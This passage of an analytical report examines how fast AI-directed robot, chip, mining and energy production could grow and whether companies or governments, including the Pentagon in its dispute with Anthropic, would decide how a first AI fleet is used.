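| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
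| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

They consider accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 the most comparable. The cases may understate the acceleration for robots, since no earlier product could replace most manual labour. They may also overstate it, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

Denain and Rivière checked what would hold production back. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually more than two years in the West, although a Western car plant can switch products in 6 to 10 months. Most parts are plentiful. The scarcest are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's output of two of the main types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

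If demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. In the yearly doubling example above, the number of new robots would exceed the current supply of reducers in the fourth year, so manufacturers would have to start expanding that supply almost immediately.

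All three studies estimate doubling times of around a year, but they measure different things. Davidson and Hadshar count robots, Binder calculates the output of a whole economy, and Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production of each type. Davidson and Hadshar's factory estimate starts from the same kind of American data as Binder's, so the agreement between those two studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

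In the early years, Davidson and Hadshar expect a tenfold gain in output from people working under AI direction, while Binder expects total production to take several years just to double. Binder's slower start is more believable, because ten times the output needs far more steel, electricity and machine tools, however skilfully people work. The delays that Denain and Rivière found in building factories also suggest a slower start.

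### Carl Shulman's account, and why chips would come first

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, described much of this earlier, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He expected AI systems to start with the work that has the quickest effect. They would improve software first, because better software gets more out of every existing chip at once. Next they would operate cars and robots that already accept remote control, and then they would direct people, whose manual labor would be worth more than their expertise.

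Car factories would be converted to make robots. The car industry makes over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman calculates that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. In less than a year, the robots could do more physical work than all humans combined, and their number would then double within months.

Denain and Rivière's figures make that first year very hard to believe. Building a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times the present supply of reducers, and car factories don't make such parts in anywhere near those quantities. Unlike Denain and Rivière, Shulman assumes that AI far better than any human engineer is designing the robots and managing every step. Such systems might find a design that needs fewer precision gears, but they would still have to build and equip the factories for it.

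Shulman's argument for making chips early is stronger. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he compares a $30,000 Nvidia H100 with a professional who earns $100 an hour. If the chip can do that person's job, it earns back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Rapid expansion would raise the price, because chip makers would have to pay for new factories within a year or so. Even if the price rose several times over, the chips would still pay for themselves within months.

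Customers still pay far less than $100 an hour to use a chip. An H100 rented at $3 an hour takes nearly 14 months to earn back $30,000, before electricity and other costs. Shulman's calculation applies only once AI can do a professional's whole job, and even then competition between chip owners would push the price down.

Robots would need chips as well. If each of 100 million robots used as much computing power as one copy of a model like Claude, they would need the equivalent of about 67 million H100s, more than three times what chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Smaller onboard models could do much of the control with less computing power, but an owner planning a large robot workforce would still want more chip factories. These factories take years to build, as does much of the equipment that generates their electricity, which is another reason to start on both early.

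Consumer goods can wait because they don't help to make anything else, whereas a new machine tool can help to make thousands of other machines. In Binder's model, a fully automated economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, so it grows eightfold in five years. One that reinvests everything grows 32-fold in the same time. If it then switched half its output to consumer goods, people would get four times as much as in the other economy. But they would first have to live through five very lean years, which few elected governments could survive.

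A government that fears a rival has another reason to accept the wait. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the rival's output, and the government can use that capacity to make weapons. The strategic value is less clear for a company, because it has to keep selling products while it builds.

### Objections and replies

A shortage of one part can stop an assembly line, and supply chains for robots are long. Denain and Rivière argue that the part most likely to cause a shortage, the reducer, is fairly easy to make compared with a chip. Manufacturers work to within micrometres but need no clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. More dexterous hands would use up much of that gain, since a robot with many joints in each finger could need three times as many reducers.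 Chinese makers accounted for over 97 per cent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). An American owner would therefore probably have to build up suppliers at home or depend on a rival.

New factories also need people who can install and adjust precision equipment. Shulman agrees that a shortage of these workers slows chip makers today, but argues that enough people are available and that an AI system could train them through a headset. This is plausible for tasks where the main difficulty is knowing what to do next, but less convincing for manual skills that take years of practice. Nobody has yet tried it at the scale of a chip factory.

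Governments might refuse permits, as many did for nuclear power. Shulman answers that a country gave up only slightly cheaper electricity by refusing nuclear plants, whereas refusing robots could leave it many times poorer than its neighbours. He expects that somewhere like the United Arab Emirates would accept them and others would follow. Binder makes the same argument about American states. Shulman and Binder may underestimate how much a small country has to import. It would need chips and machine tools from the United States, China or their allies, which could refuse to sell them. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states would have an advantage here, and might win the industrial race after losing the race to human-level AI.

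Companies may also hesitate to build factories for customers who don't exist yet. Shulman notes that the chip maker TSMC expanded cautiously because a new plant is ruinous if demand falls. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so people would not run out of things to want. But people may want things they can't pay for, especially if they have lost their wages to robots. In the early years, most of the demand would have to come from investors and governments.

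Some jobs may be impossible to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone who used to do the other nineteen could switch to that one. The calculation treats workers as interchangeable, but retraining them would slow this growth.

Binder answers the simplest objection, that today's robots can't do the work, by arguing that their bodies are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. The machines lacked something that could control them without a person.

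### What robots could do in late 2026

AI's control of robots improved quickly that autumn. In September people found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model without special training for robots, could steer a robot arm directly. Earlier language models had mostly planned the steps and left the movements to a specialised program. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark ahead of specialised models, but paused for seconds at a time to work out its next movement.

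The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks, 30 times each, with a real two-armed robot. ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra's success rate was 19.6 per cent in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model could also tie a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had managed in the test.

Other results were much more uneven. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested models' control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but none put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack.

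Factory robots also need to work quickly. According to Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but took 18.56 seconds to work out each move. Putting a pen in a holder took it four hours and cost $55. On one BMW production line, a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, enough time for Astra to work out about two moves.

Shipments of humanoid robots were rising fast. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites the research firm Counterpoint's figures of over 16,000 shipped in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. The counts are uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists global estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, but also a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

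Few of these robots replaced workers. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the latest growth to robots that serve the public in parks, shops and other venues. Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) finds that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated in October that the number doing real work was in the low thousands. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites that estimate and reports that the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics had revenue of only $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots.

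Agility has an order for 1,000 robots, due to start shipping in 2027, but it comes from a related company. The order is for $300 million, or $300,000 a robot, which is three times the cost in Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, though the price may include services. The warehouse company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

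Tesla's plans are far larger. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that the company has started early production of its Optimus robot and installed most of a production line designed to make a million a year. Elon Musk, the chief executive, expects the line to take a year or longer to reach that rate and shipments to customers to start in 2027. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's reducers could support only half the line's full output, so Tesla will need new suppliers or a different design to reach it.

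The owner of a fleet can use AI copies in robotics without waiting for any of these companies. Williams expects engineers to use models like Astra to build simulations and generate training data for smaller, faster robot programs. Astra can also check the movements that a specialised program proposes. In one test that Huxiu describes, this raised the program's success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 per cent without retraining.

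## Would mining and energy be early uses?

Chip, robot and drone factories all depend on metals and electricity. New mines and power stations take years to build, so an owner might want AI copies working on them well before building the factories. The case for electricity is much stronger, because data centres can use more of it immediately. A newly discovered copper deposit may not produce metal until the early 2040s.

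### A copper mine from discovery to metal

Paul Manalo, an analyst at the data company S&P Global, studied 127 mines and found that exploration and feasibility studies took 12.4 years on average for copper mines (Manalo 2023). The investment site Crux Investor reports S&P's averages for the later steps across several metals.

| Step | Typical duration | What AI could shorten | What AI could not shorten |
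|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and feasibility studies | 12.4 years | Choosing where to drill, modelling the deposit, designing the mine | Drilling, laboratory tests on the ore |
| Permits | About 2 years in Australia and Canada, 7 to 10 in the United States | Writing and checking applications | Public hearings, court cases, seasonal measurements of rivers |
| Wait between studies and construction | 1.7 years | Contracts, financial models, remaining permit applications | Low metal prices, investors' doubts |
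| Construction | 2.3 years | Ordering, scheduling | Digging, pouring concrete, installing machinery |
| Extraction | Life of the mine | Planning blasts, directing trucks | The quality of the ore |
| Refining | Life of the plant | Adjusting temperatures and chemicals | The energy that the reactions need |

Permits overlap with other steps, so these durations don't add up to a total.

In many disputes over permits, paperwork is a small part of the problem. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) describes the Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador, which received its environmental licence in June 2025. Farmers and Indigenous groups protested because the site is close to an important source of water, and the government revoked the licence in October. A better-written application would hardly have changed the protesters' minds. In Arizona, Native American tribes consider the site of the planned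 Resolution copper mine sacred. The project got through the hardest part of federal permitting in March 2026, but it still needs state permits, and the ore is a kilometre underground. The mine may open in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the ore was discovered.

Trouble raising money can also delay mines for years. The owners of Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine finished their feasibility study in 2011 but struggled to secure funds, and production began only in 2018, according to Manalo (2024). A rich owner could have avoided much of that delay without AI.

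Once a mine is open, the main difficulty is the amount of rock to process. Typical copper ore is now about 0.5 per cent copper, down from 2 per cent in 1900, so each tonne of metal takes at least 200 tonnes of ore. A mill grinds the ore and separates out a concentrate of about 30 per cent copper, which a smelter and refinery turn into pure metal. AI could adjust the mill continuously to lose less copper, but the mill would still have to grind all the ore.

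### How much sooner would the mine open?

Crux Investor's average of 16.3 years from discovery to production consists of 12.3 years of exploration and studies, the 1.7-year wait and 2.3 years of construction. If AI halved the time spent on desk work (analysis, design and paperwork) and changed nothing else, the time saved would depend on how much of each step is desk work, which S&P does not report. It seems reasonable to assume that half of the 1.7-year wait is desk work, and construction can be treated as entirely physical.

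| Desk work as a share of exploration and studies | Time saved | Discovery to production |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 years | 14.6 years |
| 40% | 2.9 years | 13.4 years |
| 60% | 4.1 years | 12.2 years |

In the middle case, the mine opens about 18 per cent sooner. Even if AI made all the desk work instant, the mine would still take 10.5 years to open.

An owner in a hurry would therefore look for a deposit with a finished feasibility study. On these averages, such a deposit needs only four more years. Halving the paperwork would save about five months of that, far less than the owner saves by choosing a project that is ready to build.

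The averages depend heavily on which mines the analysts count. Manalo's 2026 study gives 14 years for 203 mines that have opened and nearly 30 for 29 that have not. The first figure leaves out the projects with the worst delays, which make up most of the second group. For the United States, S&P's studies have given 13 years, based on just three mines, then almost 29 years when unopened mines were included. A third S&P study, Manalo (2025), *From 6 years to 18 years*, gives 19.1 years. The 16.3 years in the example is a reasonable middle figure, but a mine that local people strongly oppose could take twice as long or never open.

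### What have mines already automated?

Driverless haul trucks are the clearest success. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 at surface mines in July, including some that are equipped to run without drivers but may still have them. China had 3,843, up from 2,090 a year earlier and 562 in 2024, according to Mining Technology. Three Chinese energy companies, led by Guanghui Energy, run the largest fleets, followed by the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto.

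The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April, at a gold mine in Nevada. Its trucks have moved over 11.5 billion tonnes of material, as Pitts reports in the trade magazine Skillings. In the same magazine, Langford writes that driverless trucks are on average 15 to 25 per cent more productive than trucks with drivers. The gain is plausible, since driverless trucks accelerate smoothly and keep to the best speed on steep roads, but Langford doesn't say how it was measured. More productive trucks also don't increase a mine's metal output if its mill is already running at full capacity.

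None of this needed human-level AI. The trucks follow mapped routes on private roads, which is much easier than driving in a city. Plenty is left to automate, because driverless and remote-controlled machines make up only about 4.2 per cent of the main types of mining equipment, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*.

There is much less evidence that AI-guided exploration works. The best-known case is the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia, where the American company KoBold Metals uses AI to decide where to drill. Drilling has confirmed rich ore, but earlier companies had already found the deposit. Mingomba therefore provides some evidence that AI can help map a deposit, but very little that it can find ore where geologists would not have looked.

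Better exploration could still save a lot of money. If one in 50 promising sites becomes a mine and each site costs $10 million to drill, a company spends $500 million on drilling for every mine it opens. An AI system that doubled the success rate would cut that to $250 million. The company would still face the same permits and construction.

### Why would a state pay for a mine or refinery that loses money?

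Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors. One of them, dysprosium, keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. Robots, drones and missiles use such magnets. China has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to separate and refine rare earths.

The Chinese government has used this position repeatedly. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium. In October it announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year after a summit with President Trump. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the government extended the suspension, but only until 10 January. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the truce never covered the licences for the original seven metals.

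China also singles out particular companies. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to ten American organisations. They included drone makers and MP Materials, which runs the only working rare earth mine in the United States. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes MP Materials as rich in ore but short of processing capacity, and long reliant on Chinese plants for refining. The article plainly sympathises with Beijing, but American officials worry about the same weakness.

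High prices alone are probably not enough to attract new refineries. Heavy rare earths, the group that includes dysprosium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to International Energy Agency figures that Crux Investor cites. But the Chinese government could ease its controls on the day a new refinery opened, and the price could fall most of the way back. Investors cannot plan a plant that has to run for decades around a truce that lasts two months at a time.

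Another problem is that rare earths occur together in the ore in fixed proportions, and dysprosium is a tiny part of the total. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a longer version of the growth calculations in the previous section, estimates that a large increase in magnet production would require mining and processing 50 to 100 times as much material, by mass, as the dysprosium needed. The company would have to store the rest, throw it away or sell it into an oversupplied market.

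A government may still want the refinery for its strategic value. Suppose the refinery loses $100 million a year, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that China cuts off supplies and stops $10 billion of robot and weapons production. The expected loss from a cut-off is $500 million a year, five times the cost of keeping the refinery open. The refinery's owner can't charge for that protection, so the government has to subsidise the plant or guarantee a minimum price.

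A stockpile might be cheaper for metals that factories use in small amounts, but a growing robot industry would empty it quickly. If dysprosium use doubled every year, a stockpile equal to four years of current use would last only two and a quarter years.

AI labour could help more with refining than with most of the steps before it. Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them takes a long series of delicate stages, and Chinese companies have most of the expertise. The controls that China suspended also cover some processing technology. A few thousand AI chemists and engineers could try to work out equivalent methods, though they would need a pilot plant to test them. They could not replace the Chinese equipment and specialty chemicals that Western plants also depend on.

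### Electricity already has a buyer

Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips uses about 12 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs 15 cents an hour, while the chip rents for up to $3 an hour. Even if the price of electricity rose fivefold, electricity would cost only a quarter of that $3. An owner whose chips were idle for lack of power would therefore be willing to pay far more for electricity than almost any other customer.

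A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would power some 670,000 such chips. At $3 an hour each, they would bring in about $1.4 billion a month. If AI copies could get a data centre of that size connected to the grid a month earlier, by preparing permit applications or finding errors in the connection study, they would earn their owner more than many mines earn in a year.

Running 5 million copies of a model like Claude takes the equivalent of about 3.3 million H100s. These use 5 gigawatts, or roughly a kilowatt per copy, although newer chips use less for the same work. Better software can also reduce power use. Research that halved the computing power each copy needed would free 2.5 gigawatts without a new power station, which is another reason to put AI research ahead of energy projects.

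New power stations also fit the owner's timetable much better than new mines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the usual construction time for a power station as one to three years, excluding permits. Jonathan Price, who runs the mining company Teck Resources, told a World Economic Forum discussion that data centres also take one to three years, while mines take 10 to 20 (Digital Watch, *Geopolitics of Materials*). AI can't manufacture turbines and transformers faster until it controls the factories, so the first copies would mostly speed up planning and make better use of existing power stations.

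Energy matters even more once robots start building factories. Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy could double in size using different power sources, assuming it reinvested everything and ran its factories around the clock. The figures leave out construction delays.

| Source of energy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing five times as much equipment | 14 months |
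| Nuclear power at 2030 costs | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries at 2030 costs | 18 months |

The conditions in the first row could not last long. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and Binder estimates that the rest could support roughly one doubling of the world's buildings and machines, but not a fivefold increase. Poorer metal ores would have a far smaller effect, lengthening the doubling time by about a week over the first several doublings.

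### Could natural resources stop the growth?

Davidson and Hadshar guess that raw materials will not be the bottleneck. In the footnotes to their Forethought note, they point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or improved their mines. But those adjustments often took decades. An economy that doubles every year would need them much sooner, so past experience is weaker evidence than it looks.

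Binder's estimates for individual metals are more informative. They show how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew and companies moved to poorer deposits, assuming no new technology or substitution.

| Metal | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Lithium | 1.0 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
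| Copper | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| Nickel | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 times | 4.0 times | 7.0 times |

Copper and dysprosium would become much more expensive, but mining is only about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new factories and machines, so the economy could afford the higher prices.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a much larger expansion, to 100 times today's energy use. They calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would be enough, although solar panels capture about a fifth of that energy, so they would have to cover several times that area. By their estimate, the panels would also need 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the amount in all known and suspected deposits.

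Their answer that the Earth's crust contains thousands of times more copper than that is weak, because nearly all of it is in ordinary rock. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that below a concentration of about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, so a refinery would have to break down the whole rock chemically. Binder cites estimates that this takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Their other answer, that people would find substitutes, is much better. Aluminium is extremely common, and an aluminium cable carries the same current as a copper one at half the weight, though it is thicker.

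Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the final limit, since an industry that released much more heat than the Earth gets from the sun would make the planet uninhabitable. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion robots if each used as little power as a human body. Today's designs need about ten times as much, which would still allow 10 trillion. These limits are too distant to affect how anyone uses a first fleet.

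### Would extraction lead or follow?

The first fleet would need very little new metal. Supplying its 5 gigawatts entirely with solar power would take about 25 gigawatts of panels, because panels average about a fifth of their peak output. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, those panels would need 137,500 tonnes of copper, or 0.6 per cent of the world's annual mine production. Large new demand for metals would come later, from robot factories and the power stations to run them.

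The best argument for starting on mines anyway is that they take so long to open. If robot production doubles every year from 2030, a mine planned from 2030 will open after most of the growth has happened. The planning would also use very few copies. Assigning 100 to each of the 29 unopened mines in Manalo's study would take 2,900, less than 0.1 per cent of the fleet.

But building those mines would tie up billions of dollars for years before anyone knew which metals the factories would need. AI engineers might design a motor that uses no dysprosium, or replace copper with aluminium in most cables. A company would do better to increase output at existing mines and wait for firm orders from chip and robot makers before building new ones. Most extraction would therefore follow demand from those factories. Rare earth refining is the most likely exception, since a government that fears its supply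 will be cut off can't wait until its weapons factories run short.

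## Who decides the order, companies or governments?

American companies own most of the leading AI systems and mostly decide what those systems do first. The US government buys some of the work and limits where companies can sell advanced chips. But there is no public sign that, by December 2026, it had told any developer how to divide its computing power. The closest it came was the National Security Agency's request for a pause in codebreaking research.

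### What nuclear energy and early computers suggest

Governments chose the first uses of nuclear energy. European academics had the early ideas, as Gertz and Kilcrease recount, and the US government built the bomb through the Manhattan Project during the Second World War. Private companies could run nuclear power stations only after the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

Governments also used electronic computers for military work before companies used them for business. In 1944 British codebreakers began using Colossus against German military ciphers. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and its first big job, in late 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. Lyons, a British chain of tea shops, began running routine office work on its own computer in 1951.

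With language models, by contrast, companies first sold chatbots and coding tools to the public, and the Pentagon later bought versions of them. All three cases fit the idea that whoever pays for the early machines decides what they are used for first.

Nuclear energy and computers can't show that states always take over a technology that matters for war. Both began in a world war, and neither had many private customers at the time, whereas AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers. AI companies also have more money than the old state programmes did. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, the equivalent of $100 billion today. The big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 was nearly seven times that.

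Companies that control a technology at first may not keep control of it. Companies developed much of early radio, but the US Navy took over most American stations in April 1917, when the country entered the First World War, and kept them until 1920.

### What could a government do?

| Means | How it could move computing power | Used for AI by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | Pays for chips, or for work done on them | Yes |
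| Priority orders | Put the government ahead of other customers | No known order for computing power |
| Classified access | Ties some models and chips to secret networks | Yes |
| Export controls | Keep chips out of rival countries | Yes, since 2022 |
| Takeover | Puts a company's whole fleet under state control | No |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the U.S. president require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for computing time on 100,000 chips, a cloud company would have to delay other customers' work, though the government would still pay the company.

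Presidents often use the Defense Production Act. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* lists its use for ventilators under Donald Trump, and for fire hoses and baby formula under Joe Biden. In June 2026 Trump used it for munitions after the war with Iran strained American stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that the law has become a general tool for intervening in the economy. An order for AI computing would therefore not differ much from past uses.

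So far the US government has used the Defense Production Act in AI mainly to get information and make threats. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the law that made developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the law came up again in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic an ultimatum to open up its AI.

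According to a Washington Post story that The Jerusalem Post summarises, Pentagon leaders considered using the act in November to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The law gives the president no power over a company's personnel, but an official told The Washington Post that the government could use it to force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military projects. The Pentagon denied that anyone had made such a proposal. If the story is right, officials had noticed that a government can influence every AI developer at once through the company that makes most of their chips.

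A priority order works best for a standard product. Such an order could put the Pentagon first in line for computing time, but it is less clear that it could make a company retrain a model for a use the company considers unsafe.

The government can also reduce computing by restricting the electricity supply. An emergency order in October 2026 allowed a power distributor to tell large customers to switch to back-up power if necessary. These customers could include data centres (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Such an order affects how many chips can run, but the owner still chooses which jobs to drop.

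Governments have more say over particular uses when the work is classified. Officials decide which models may run on secret networks and who may see the data, and developers that want the work must provide systems that meet their rules. Chips inside a secure facility are also hard to use for ordinary customers when classified demand is low.

Export controls affect which country has a large AI fleet but have little influence on how the owner uses it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which is one reason it has much more AI computing power than China.

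A government takeover would change the most and is legally the hardest option. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A steel mill also keeps most of its value under a new manager, but an AI developer might not, because it depends on a few thousand researchers who could resign, at least until its AI systems can do their jobs.

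### What the Pentagon bought in 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI agents for national security work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). This was a small sum for most of the companies.

| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
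| Google's parent, Alphabet | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | about $13 billion (2025, forecast) | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | about $4.5 billion (2025) | 4.4% |
| xAI | about $0.5 billion (2025, forecast) | 40% |

The two forecasts come from mid-2025 press reports, and the Anthropic figure follows from Epoch AI's estimates. All the shares are upper limits, since the Pentagon didn't have to spend the full amount or spend it within a year. Only xAI had much reason to plan its business around the contract. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours.

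The contracts could not have redirected much computing power. At $3 per chip-hour, the full $800 million would rent about 30,000 chips for a year, or 0.6 per cent of what the four developers had at the end of 2025. The department later requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, 57 times the value of the contracts.

The contracts gave the Pentagon a close working relationship with the developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from fighting and intelligence to supply. All four contracts provide for the company and the department to share information with each other. The prototypes became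 the basis of AI tools now running on the department's classified networks.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on surveillance, targeting and killing. The records support the part of her claim about close cooperation. But many are heavily redacted, and a prototype contract can't show how often soldiers use the resulting system or how many chips it runs on.

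When officers and an AI company work together, it is harder to say who decides. Officers know which problems they want to solve, but the company's engineers know what the model can do, so their advice influences which military uses come first.

### Why did the Pentagon drop Anthropic?

Anthropic wanted its contract with the US Department of Defense to restrict some uses of its models in mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, arguing that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". When negotiations failed, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

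Governments and companies each have a reasonable claim to decide. Voters can replace a government but not the head of a software company, and a commander can't plan around a supplier who may object to an operation. But a developer may know before its customer does that a model can't reliably do something the law allows. For example, when a model finds targets without a pilot, even a small error rate can send most of the attacks at civilian vehicles.

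The department settled the matter in practice by switching suppliers. On 10 September Emil Michael, its technology chief, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Everything on the Maven data system had moved months earlier. Michael said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own department's decision, so his comparison is not neutral.

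Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. That is probably the more lasting lesson. The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic because at least two competitors had systems nearly as good. If one company had been a year ahead of the rest, officials would have had to accept its conditions or use something like the Defense Production Act against it.

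Anthropic could afford to lose the contract too, though the label may cost it more if defence contractors also stop using Claude. The department had applied the label under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. As of September, the federal appeals court in Washington had not ruled on one of the cases and had left the label challenged in that case in force.

### How far will a company limit itself?

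Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced what Anthropic would do about it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work, according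 to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Copies of the model can do other work in that time, such as testing the company's security. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and proposes a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

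Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept them up for every new model.

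| Wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated how much each wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. The short wait would delay it by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so the two sets of results don't confirm each other.

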